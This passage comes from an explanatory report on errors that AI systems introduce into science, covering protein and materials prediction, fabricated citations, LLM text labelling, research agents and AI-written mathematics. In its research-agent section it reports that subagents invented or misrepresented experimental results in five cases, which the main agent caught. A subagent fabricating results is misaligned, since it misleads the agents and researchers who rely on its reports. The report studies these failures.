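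pLDDT also says little about how distant parts of a protein fit together. Two sections can each have the right shape and a high score but be in the wrong position relative to each other. A second output, the predicted aligned error, estimates mistakes of this kind.

### Confident predictions compared with experiments

To find a protein's structure experimentally, crystallographers often direct X-rays at a crystal of it and calculate a map of where its electrons are. They then fit a model of the atoms to the map and deposit the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Some researchers had suggested that where AlphaFold's prediction differs from a deposited model, the prediction might be right.

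Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested this for an earlier version of AlphaFold in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, using 102 electron density maps calculated without the deposited models. The deposited models had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. The team had used AlphaFold predictions to calculate the maps, so any resulting bias would have favoured AlphaFold.

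The table shows how far the central carbon atom of each residue was from its position in the deposited model. Distances are in ångströms (Å), and a typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. The last row compares pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

| Confidence (pLDDT) | Median difference | Share more than 2 Å away |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
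| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence score is clearly informative, but it doesn't isolate the large errors. In this sample, 86% of residues scored above 90, so that group contained about two thirds of the differences over 2 Å. The sample was also unusually favourable, since only 36% of residues across all human proteins score above 90.

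Most errors were small. Very large errors were rare, but far more common than they would be if errors followed a bell curve. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the median error and the share of very large errors.

Some large differences arise because whole sections of a protein are shifted or the structure is slightly bent. Predicted distances between atoms 4 to 8 Å apart typically differed from the deposited model by 0.1 Å, but those between atoms about 50 Å apart differed by 0.7 Å. A residue can therefore have the correct local shape, which is what pLDDT estimates, and still be more than 2 Å from its true position.

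The predicted side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another, also contained errors. To separate these errors from shifts of the whole chain, the team attached each side chain to the deposited model's main chain. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed substantially from the deposited model, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the map. In comparisons between crystal forms, the figures were 6% and 2%.

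Knowing which residues matter most doesn't help users find these errors. The publications on the 102 structures mentioned 733 residues by name, and 7% of those residues' side chains were incompatible with the maps, the same rate as for all residues. High-confidence errors with no known trigger are random in this report's sense. Other errors are systematic, such as those that occur because this version of AlphaFold does not account for bound small molecules and metal ions. Users can expect errors where these change the protein's shape.

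### How diffusion models fill gaps in the data

AlphaFold 3 generates atom positions with a diffusion model, a type of network also used in image generators. During training, the network learns to estimate original examples from copies with random noise added. To generate something new, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network's estimates to remove it a little at a time.

Suppose the training data contain only the numbers 1 and 2, equally often, and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. For a noisy value x, the best estimate of the original number is:

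estimate = 1 + 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 1.5)/s²))

Noisy values of 1.49 and 1.51 give estimates of 1.49 and 1.51 when the noise is heavy (s = 0.5), but 1.02 and 1.98 when it is light (s = 0.05). Near the end of the process, the correct estimate therefore jumps from about 1 to about 2 at the midpoint. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so they replace the jump with a slope. A value near the midpoint can then end up as 1.4, a number that never occurs in the data.

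In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed experimentally that diffusion models can produce outputs between clusters (modes) in the data, which is called mode interpolation. They trained a network on 50,000 numbers from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, then generated 100 million new numbers. Some fell in the gaps, where the true distribution has practically no probability. This happened less often with more training data or wider gaps. With 25 clusters in a square grid, the false outputs lay between clusters that were nearest neighbours.

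When the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the mathematically correct ones, they saw no false outputs. This is strong evidence that smoothing caused the false outputs.

The same team trained a model on pictures that each contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of its outputs contained the same shape twice. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some hands with extra or missing fingers. Smoothing could plausibly explain the hand errors too, but the researchers could not repeat the decisive check because nobody knows the true distribution of hand photographs.

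Aithal and colleagues also built a filter that records how the network's estimate of the finished output changes over a range of steps and discards outputs whose estimates have high variance. On the artificial data sets, it removed 95 to 96% of false outputs and kept 95 to 98% of valid ones. On 130 hand images that the researchers labeled themselves, it removed 80% of the false ones and kept 81% of the valid ones.

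When errors are rare, even a good filter can discard about as many valid outputs as false ones. If 5% of 1,000 pictures of shapes were false, the filter would remove about 48 of the 50 false pictures and about 48 of the 950 valid ones. About 0.3% of the remaining pictures would be false.

Rathkopf objects that such a filter is too conservative for science, because an output between known clusters may be a discovery that the training data did not make explicit rather than an error. The objection is reasonable, though it applies more to the filter than to the formal definition of hallucination. Aithal and colleagues define a hallucination as an output with almost no probability under the real distribution, which would exclude a true discovery. But researchers can't calculate this probability for an unexplored subject, so the filter uses unstable estimates as a sign of hallucination instead.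 It is unknown whether real discoveries also produce unstable estimates.

In these experiments, the random starting noise determines which outputs fall into a gap, so the errors differ from run to run.

### Invented structure in disordered regions

Many proteins have disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues warn that AlphaFold 3 may produce plausible-looking structure in these regions, an error they call hallucination. Its diffusion model gives sharply defined local geometry even when the network's predictions of atom positions are uncertain. This lets it handle many kinds of molecule without special rules, but also makes a wrong structure look convincing.

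To reduce invented structure in disordered regions, AlphaFold 3's developers added predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model to the training data. The earlier model usually showed these regions as long, loose loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same. This greatly reduced the problem, and the remaining invented regions typically have very low confidence scores. Mode interpolation may contribute to these errors, but Aithal and colleagues did not test proteins.

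Diffusion can't be the only cause, because AlphaFold 2 did not use it and made similar errors. *Fold or flop* examined AlphaFold 2's predictions for 273 proteins with experimentally confirmed disorder. In some groups of proteins, the model assigned regular structure to up to 80% of the disordered residues, mostly as long helices. This error is systematic, because the same kind of false structure recurs in an identifiable kind of region.

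Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, compared AlphaFold 3's predictions with experimental records for 72 mostly disordered proteins. They counted a residue as predicted to be ordered if its confidence score (pLDDT) was above 70 and disordered if it was below. The predictions disagreed with the records for 32% of residues. They classed 22% of residues as hallucinations and attributed the other 10% to regions known to change structure, for example when they bind to another molecule.

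The 22% figure includes ordered residues that AlphaFold 3 gave low confidence, so it is not a rate of invented structure. A low score is also only a weak sign that the model predicted disorder. For 45 of the proteins, the database had no information on structural changes, so some "hallucinated" regions may fold under other conditions.

Gopalan and Narayanan generated 15 predictions per protein from three random seeds, and the confidence scores barely changed between runs. They call the hallucinations "non-deterministic" in their conclusion, but their results don't support this. A user who knows that a protein is disordered can be careful with its predicted structure, but these recurring errors may be impossible to foresee for a protein that nobody has studied.

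AlphaFold 3 can also predict the wrong shape for a protein that has several. Cereblon, part of the cell's system for disposing of proteins, is open on its own and closed when a drug is bound to it. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases, including in all ten samples it generated for the unbound protein.

Repeated runs do help predict how antibodies, the immune proteins that attach to foreign molecules, bind to their targets. The top-ranked predictions kept improving up to 1,000 seeds, so some of these errors vary between runs, and the confidence score is good enough to help select a better answer. Abramson and colleagues did not see such a large gain for other kinds of molecule.

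### Molecules with the wrong handedness

Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. This property is called chirality, and the two forms can have very different effects in the body. The atoms that determine the form are called chiral centres. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts the wrong form at these atoms, even though its input includes the correct one.

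Abramson and colleagues found chirality errors in 4.4% of predictions on a standard test of small molecules bound to proteins. This figure is for the best-ranked of 25 predictions per target, and the ranking penalised wrong chirality. Users who generate fewer predictions or rank them differently may see more errors.

Carbohydrates are much harder to predict because they have many chiral centres. *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods* (Luthfi, Simpkin and colleagues, 2026) found at least one structural error in 85.8% of 900 AlphaFold 3 models inspected by hand. Most were chirality errors, but 15.2% of the models had false double bonds and 3.9% had rings that were wrongly flat. The models covered only 15 different carbohydrates, so the error rate may not hold for others.

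Counting errors by molecule gives a much higher rate than counting them by chiral centre. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* reports that AlphaFold 3 predicted 84% of chiral centres correctly in another set of small molecules. If errors were independent, the model would get every centre right in only about 17% (0.84¹⁰) of molecules with ten centres.

Attempts to correct these errors have introduced new ones. Boltz-1x, an open alternative to AlphaFold 3, steers its outputs towards valid chemistry as it generates them. Luthfi and colleagues found chirality errors in only 1% of its models, but 22.1% had an improperly arranged sugar unit. A different way of entering carbohydrates into AlphaFold 3 removed the chirality errors from the 13 carbohydrates they could test, but it also deleted the same end atom from every model. As a result, two carbohydrates that differed only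 at that end gave identical results. The missing atom is a systematic error that users can check for.

The evidence on amino acids is less consistent. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of the L form, while some experimental drugs use the mirror-image D form. *HighRes_Builder* reports that AlphaFold 3 consistently turns D-amino acids into L ones, which would be a systematic error. *Mirror-Peptidizer* cites an average error rate of 51% for short chains of D-amino acids and compares it to random guessing. If AlphaFold 3 always chose the L form, its error rate on chains made entirely of D-amino acids would be 100%. The two findings conflict unless the test molecules differed, so it is unknown whether this error is random or systematic.

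### Weather forecasts

GenCast, a Google DeepMind diffusion model trained on decades of reconstructed past weather, uses different random seeds to produce a set of forecasts, called an ensemble. In 2024, Price and colleagues reported that GenCast was more accurate than the leading conventional ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable and forecast time.

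Forecasters can use the spread of an ensemble to judge how uncertain its forecast is. The spread–skill ratio divides this spread by the typical error of the ensemble's average forecast, so a value below 1 indicates overconfidence. According to Rathkopf, GenCast's ratio stayed close to 1 across a range of forecast times. He argues that hallucinations appear as outliers because they differ between runs, but errors shared by every forecast do not.

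Record-breaking weather can cause such shared errors because the training data contain nothing as extreme at that place and time of year. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the European centre's physics-based model. The physics-based model was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast times. The AI models underestimated temperatures during record heat and overestimated them during record cold, and their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins.

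These errors are systematic and result from distribution shift. A forecaster can't be certain in advance that a record will be broken, but can treat an AI forecast close to the record as possibly too mild. The comparison did not include GenCast, so it doesn't show whether GenCast has the same bias.

### New materials

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers used a model called GNoME to predict about 380,000 new stable crystals. That year, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. Chemists disputed both results.

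Leeman and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray measurements in 2024 and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. One reason was that the automated analysis was unreliable. Another was that the predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real crystals, different elements often share positions at random, and many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials with shared positions. The A-Lab's developers accepted that a person could analyse the measurements better but defended their demonstration of an autonomous laboratory.

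Cheetham and Seshadri reviewed GNoME's crystal predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. A correctly predicted crystal can still be a minor variation on a known material, so this finding does not show that the predicted crystals are unstable.

Ignoring that different elements can share positions in a crystal is a systematic error, and chemists can look for it in compounds whose elements readily replace one another. Nobody knows how many of GNoME's other predictions are wrong, because laboratories have made only a small fraction of the predicted compounds.

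### Medical images

Some networks convert one type of medical scan into another, which could spare patients a second scan. In 2018, Cohen, Luck and Honari tested such networks on brain scans, varying how many training images of the target type showed tumours. The network removed tumours from patients' scans when all of those images showed healthy brains, and added tumours to scans of healthy brains when all of them showed tumours.

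Training rewarded the network for outputs that resembled the target images as a group, including how often tumours appeared. The error is therefore systematic for a developer who knows the mix of training images, but a doctor who sees only the converted scan cannot tell that a tumour is missing.

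## What errors do language models bring into research?

Researchers use language models to find references, label texts, copy data out of articles, summarise findings, run experiments and write proofs. The number of resulting errors that reach published papers depends largely on how easy the output is to check and whether anybody checks it.

### Two audits of fabricated references

References are among the easiest outputs to check, because the cited work either exists or doesn't. Even so, two large audits from 2026 found many references to works that don't exist, though their totals differ widely.

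*Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), examined 2.47 million open-access papers dated from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. The team kept the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed index gives each article. A program looked up each number and compared the article's title with the title in the reference. Automatic filters and a language model then removed mismatches that looked like formatting problems, such as shortened titles. The team classed a remaining reference as fabricated if its title did not appear in any of four databases.

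A detection system found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to about 57 in early 2026. Over the same period, the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 to one in 277. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and estimated that 91% of the references the system flags are fabricated. They did not measure how many fabricated references it misses.

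In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many references were hallucinated among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. They searched for each title in two large catalogues of research, used a language model to remove non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, and then searched Google Scholar. Some references remained unmatched even in papers written before language models were common, for example because a catalogue did not include the source. The unmatched share was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply, and Zhao and colleagues count the rise as hallucinated references. If 10 of every 1,000 references were unmatched before and 14 are unmatched now, the method counts 4 per 1,000 as hallucinated but does not identify which 4 of the 14 they are.

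By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) were hallucinated, as were 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 1.91% on SSRN (social sciences and law) and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025.

### Why the totals differ

The larger total covers one year and the smaller one covers more than three, so the yearly rates differ even more than the totals do. Zhao and colleagues included three archives of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. But PubMed Central accounts for almost two thirds of their estimate for August 2025, so the preprints can't explain most of the difference.

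In a rough comparison limited to PubMed Central, the two estimates still differ by a factor of about 27. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample had 51 references on average, so at a rate of 0.27%, 10,000 papers would contain about 1,400 hallucinated references. Topaz and colleagues found 51 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025.

Much of this gap probably comes from the requirement for a PubMed identifier. An article that doesn't exist has no identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if an author, a language model or a publisher's software had given it a false number or one that belonged to another article. Topaz and colleagues excluded 28.5 million references without identifiers. Most were to websites, books and similar sources, but references to nonexistent articles would tend to be among them too. The filters may also have removed some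 fabricated references.

Zhao and colleagues' method could overcount hallucinations, because if authors now cite more sources that catalogues don't cover, it would count the increase as hallucination. The team still considers its estimate conservative, because it counts only titles that don't exist and tolerates spelling mistakes. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum. The accuracy of the team's larger figure depends on how stable the share of references that go unmatched for ordinary reasons has been.

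### How much of the increase is due to AI?

Neither audit traced individual references to a language model. Topaz and colleagues point out that fabricated references can also come from deliberate misconduct or from paper mills (businesses that produce and sell fake research). Their evidence for a link with AI is mainly the timing of the increase.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated language model use in each arXiv subfield from the wording of abstracts. This estimate had a correlation of 0.44 with the rate of hallucinated references, so differences in estimated use account for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing also had more hallucinated references. These correlations don't prove that AI use caused the errors, since careless authors might both use AI more and check their references less. But AI use explains the sharp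 rise in all four archives better than any other explanation does.

Experiments confirm that language models readily invent references when asked for them. Zhao and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models hallucinated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they generated. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models. When not asked for citations, the models gave no formal ones in 3,030 responses, so in this experiment they fabricated citations only when asked to cite.

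The same study found that the accuracy of citations rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same one. Agreement is more informative here than on the multiple-choice questions discussed earlier, where models often choose the same wrong option. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, but a model can invent almost any title, so two models rarely invent the same one. Requiring agreement probably favours famous works, however, because several models are more likely to remember them.

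### Which references are false and who notices

Most affected papers contain only a few false references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that 91% of the papers Topaz and colleagues flagged had one or two. A reader therefore can't identify the problem from the general quality of the reference list.

Hallucinated references follow patterns across many papers. Zhao and colleagues found that real people named as authors on hallucinated references had 68.8% more publications than those listed on comparable real references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that fabricated citations tend to list fewer authors, and that a program using only such features could often recognise them, even when they came from models it had not been trained on. Hallucinated references are also more common in papers by small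 teams and by authors with few earlier publications. These patterns help an auditor decide where to look, but they aren't enough for an ordinary reader to identify which reference is false.

Existing checks miss most of the errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv pass moderation, although moderators don't systematically check reference lists. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and 85.3% of those references were still there. Some of these will have been ordinary unmatched references rather than hallucinations. Retraction Watch reports that publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers in the *Lancet* audit when it was carried out.

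Neither audit covers references to real articles that don't support the claims they are cited for. Zhao and colleagues think this error is more common than invented titles and harder to detect. Mohammad Hosseini, a researcher in AI ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or incomplete AI-generated citations are a bigger problem than wholly invented ones. He also criticised the *Lancet* audit for not separating references that are essential to a paper's conclusions from incidental ones.

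### How small labelling errors change a study's conclusion

Social scientists often need to sort thousands of texts into categories, a task they call coding or annotation. Language models now do much of this work. Even if a model labels 95% of the texts correctly, the effect of its errors on a study depends on which texts it mislabels.

Suppose a researcher has 500 posts that mention a certain politician and 500 that don't, and 100 posts in each group describe content moderation as a problem. A model finds all 200 of these, but also wrongly counts 40 other posts in the first group and 8 in the second. It has labeled 95.2% of the posts correctly. The measured shares are now 28% and 21.6%, and a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were really the same. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the researcher would report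 a difference that doesn't exist. If the 48 errors were split equally between the groups, both shares would be 24.8% and the researcher would find no difference.

Labeling errors that are equally common in two groups can still hide a real difference between them. If 20% of one group and 30% of the other have a trait, and the model reverses a random 10% of labels in each group, the measured shares are 26% and 34%. The difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8, which makes it harder to detect in a small sample.

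### Wrong conclusions in replicated studies

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They took 37 annotation tasks from 21 data sets, including judging the tone of news, detecting hate speech and classifying sentences in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. They tested 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, with five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels.

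The team then wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. For each one, they ran the same statistical test on human labels and on the model's labels. They counted the conclusion from the model's labels as wrong if only one set of labels showed a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
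|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The rate of false differences is the share of errors among hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference. The rates of missed and reversed differences are shares of the hypotheses for which human labels did show one. The overall risk is half the sum of the three rates, so it gives both groups equal weight and can differ from the share of all 2,361 hypotheses with errors.

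The smallest model's overall risk was close to that of random labels, but its mistakes were different. Random labels rarely produce a false difference, but they almost always hide a true one. Labels from language models revealed more of the true differences but also produced more false ones. For several models and tasks, these labels led to more wrong conclusions than artificial random errors at the same labelling performance. This suggests that the models' errors were concentrated in certain kinds of text, as in the example of the posts.

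The failures would have been hard to foresee. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on a common performance measure but led to the wrong conclusion about half the time. High agreement between human annotators did not predict a low risk either. Results near the significance threshold were especially unreliable, but a statistical model that included the task, the language model, its performance and the type of prompt explained only 15% of the variation in wrong conclusions.

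Researchers could get different conclusions by changing the model or the wording of the prompt. Random sampling did not cause these differences, because the models ran at temperature zero. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false significant difference. A researcher who wanted a particular result could therefore try several combinations and report only the one that produced it.

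### What reduced the risk

Larger models reduced the overall risk, but with diminishing returns. In the Llama family, moving from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters lowered it by about 14 percentage points, while moving from 8 billion to 70 billion lowered it by only 5. Choosing the model that did best on a sample of human labels lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. Prompt style, such as whether the prompt included examples, had very little effect after accounting for the other factors.

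Human labels helped most. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false differences was about 10%. The rate was at least 30% when Baumann and colleagues mixed human and model labels without correction. Using 1,000 human labels alone reduced the overall risk to about 20%. Statistical corrections for the model's errors also reduced false differences, but caused researchers to miss more real ones.

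These results probably overstate how often a published finding would be false. Many hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword, not from a theory that a researcher had reason to test. A result also counts as an error if human labels give a p-value of 0.051 and model labels give 0.049, although the evidence is almost the same. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which would normally make the task easier for the models. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

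### Data extraction for systematic reviews

A systematic review combines the results of all relevant studies on a question. Researchers must copy details such as the number of patients and the size of an effect from every study, and people make many mistakes doing so.

*Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner et al., 2025) compared two methods of data extraction within six ongoing reviews. Either a version of the language model Claude extracted the data and a person checked them, or people did all the work. Across 9,341 data items from 63 studies, the error rate was 9.0% with AI and 11.0% without it. Major errors affected 2.5% and 2.7% of items, respectively. The most common error with both methods was missing an item. Using AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

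The 9.0% error rate was measured after a person had checked the model's work, so it is not the error rate of the model alone. The combined method was slightly more accurate than the usual one, but a reader who saw the 9.0% without the comparison with people might conclude that AI had made the reviews worse.

### Summaries that generalise too far

Errors in summaries often go in one direction, toward overly broad conclusions. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than those in the originals. For example, if a study reports that a drug helped the patients in one trial, a summary might say that the drug is effective without mentioning that the evidence comes from those patients.

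Most of the models overgeneralised in their summaries even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Compared with human-written summaries, the models' had almost five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

This error is systematic, so comparing several summaries may not reveal it. But a reader who knows about the tendency can check a summary's main claim against the population and conditions in the original study.

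### Agents that do research

Research agents combine several of these tasks and also run experiments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

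Reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all the technical problems themselves. Their mistakes were mainly in choosing what to test and interpreting the results. In the study of distribution shift, an agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In the other study, the agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

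Other AI systems reviewed the work and identified many of the same weaknesses. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without rethinking the research. Another run on the distribution-shift question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems. These errors of judgment are therefore largely systematic, and a supervisor can look for them.

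False reports of results were less predictable. The agents delegated some work to subagents, which are separate runs of a model that each handle one part of a task. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check this work and caught all five, so none of these errors reached the final papers. The study doesn't give the total number of subagent reports, so the error rate can't be calculated.

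The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues have released most of the material so that other experts can judge it.

In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener and colleagues describe a research agent that reads articles and analyses data over many hours. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for statements from the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined or interpreted findings. At the overall rate, if errors were independent, a report with 20 statements would be free of errors only about 1% of the time. The sample is small and the agent's developers reported the results, but the results suggest that readers should check an agent's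 interpretations with particular care.

### Errors in AI-written mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Because OpenAI selected the manuscripts this way, they don't show how often the model fails.

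A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. One small mistake can invalidate several papers, so counting flawed papers may overstate the number of separate errors.

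Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI attributes the discovery to an internal audit. Infobae's later report, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), says experts detected it.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total. This is not an error rate for the collection, because mathematicians have not checked most of it and some of the revisions were minor. About 42% of the main results have formal proofs in the proof checker Lean, so these results are the best supported.

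The evidence for the rest is much weaker. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects that most of the results are correct or repairable but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings.

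Poorly written proofs take longer to check. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Errors in such a proof may go unnoticed because few experts will make the effort to read it.

Checking a proof formally also doesn't show whether the result is new or whether the paper credits earlier work. OpenAI had published an earlier, smaller set of results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and its staff helped write the proofs in Lean. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade.

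The table compares the errors in this section. The rates have different denominators, so they don't show which use of AI is safest.

| Type of error | Measured rate | Who caught it | Random or systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references with a PubMed identifier | About 57 per 10,000 biomedical papers in early 2026 | Auditors, after publication | Random for readers |
| Estimated hallucinated references in four archives | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025 | Auditors, as a total only; moderators and journals stopped a minority | Individual cases random; bias towards prominent authors systematic |
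| Wrong conclusions from AI-labeled texts | 31% to 50%, depending on the model | Researchers who compared the results with human labels | Partly systematic, but hard to foresee without human labels |
| Errors in data extracted for reviews | 9.0% with AI and a human check; 11.0% with people alone | Independent adjudicators | Mostly omissions; which items are missing is random |
| Overgeneralised summaries | 26% to 73% for three models | Researchers who compared them with the originals | Systematic |
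| Poor research judgment by agents | Both papers rejected | Authors of the original studies | Systematic |
| Invented or misreported results from subagents | Five cases; no rate available | The main agent | Random |
| Inaccurate statements in Kosmos reports | 20.6% of 102 statements | Independent scientists | Individual cases random; more common in interpretation |
| Errors in AI-written mathematics | 3 of 722 manuscripts withdrawn and 14 revised; true rate unknown | OpenAI or outside experts; accounts differ | Random, but shared by papers that depend on each other |

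## How can a study reach valid conclusions from AI outputs that contain errors?

Many researchers need an average over thousands of AI labels, such as the share of posts that contain hate speech, but don't need every label to be right. They can estimate this average from faulty labels if people also check a random sample. Without that sample, collecting more AI labels doesn't remove the error in the average, even when the individual mistakes are random.

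### Why random errors don't average out

A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of positive items that it labels positive, and its *specificity* is the share of negative items that it labels negative. Suppose both are 90%, and 100 of 1,000 posts contain hate speech. The classifier flags 90 of the hateful posts and 90 of the 900 others. It therefore flags 18% of the posts instead of 10%, and half of those flags are wrong. The mistakes don't cancel out because there are far more negative posts than positive ones, so 90 false alarms outweigh 10 misses. If the true share is p:

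measured share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

With both rates at 90%, this equals 10% + 0.8p, which equals p only when p is 50%. The factor of 0.8 reduced the difference between the two groups in the earlier example from 10 percentage points to 8, and the reduction is the same for a thousand posts or a million. If the error rates differ between the groups, a false difference can appear.

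If the measured share is wrong, a larger sample makes it more misleading because the margin of error shrinks around the wrong value. For example, if 10% of 10,000 posts are hateful but the AI labels 18% as hateful, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17.2% to 18.8%. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a study with labels that were 90% accurate, and only 40% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. In the labelling tests described in the previous section, Baumann and colleagues found that even when AI labels led to the right conclusion about a difference, the estimated size of that difference was wrong by 41% to 77% on average.

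A researcher who knows the sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for p, but small mistakes in these rates matter. If the measured share is 18%, assuming a specificity of 92% instead of 90% changes the result from 10% to 12.2%. The rates may also differ between groups and data sets, so an accuracy figure published for other texts is not enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) measures the error directly on a random sample and subtracts it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, describe the method, which Angelopoulos and other colleagues had introduced earlier that year, and improve it. For an average, the basic version is:

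estimate = mean AI label over all items + mean of (human label − AI label) over the checked sample

Suppose 10,000 posts have only AI labels, and people check another 500 drawn at random from the same source. About 50 of the 500 are hateful. The same classifier misses 5 of these and wrongly flags 45 other posts. Each miss counts as +1 and each false alarm as −1, so the mean difference is (5 − 45)/500, or −8 percentage points. The classifier flags 18% of the 10,000 posts, so the corrected estimate is 18% − 8% = 10%, which is the true share. This also works for systematic errors and errors that several models share, because people can measure the errors without knowing their cause.

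The estimate still varies by chance with the sample. Its standard error, the typical size of this variation, follows from:

standard error² = variance of AI labels / 10,000 + variance of (human label − AI label) / 500

The table compares two cases, each with equal sensitivity and specificity. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Method | 50% positive, 95% accuracy | 10% positive, 90% accuracy |
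|---|---|---|
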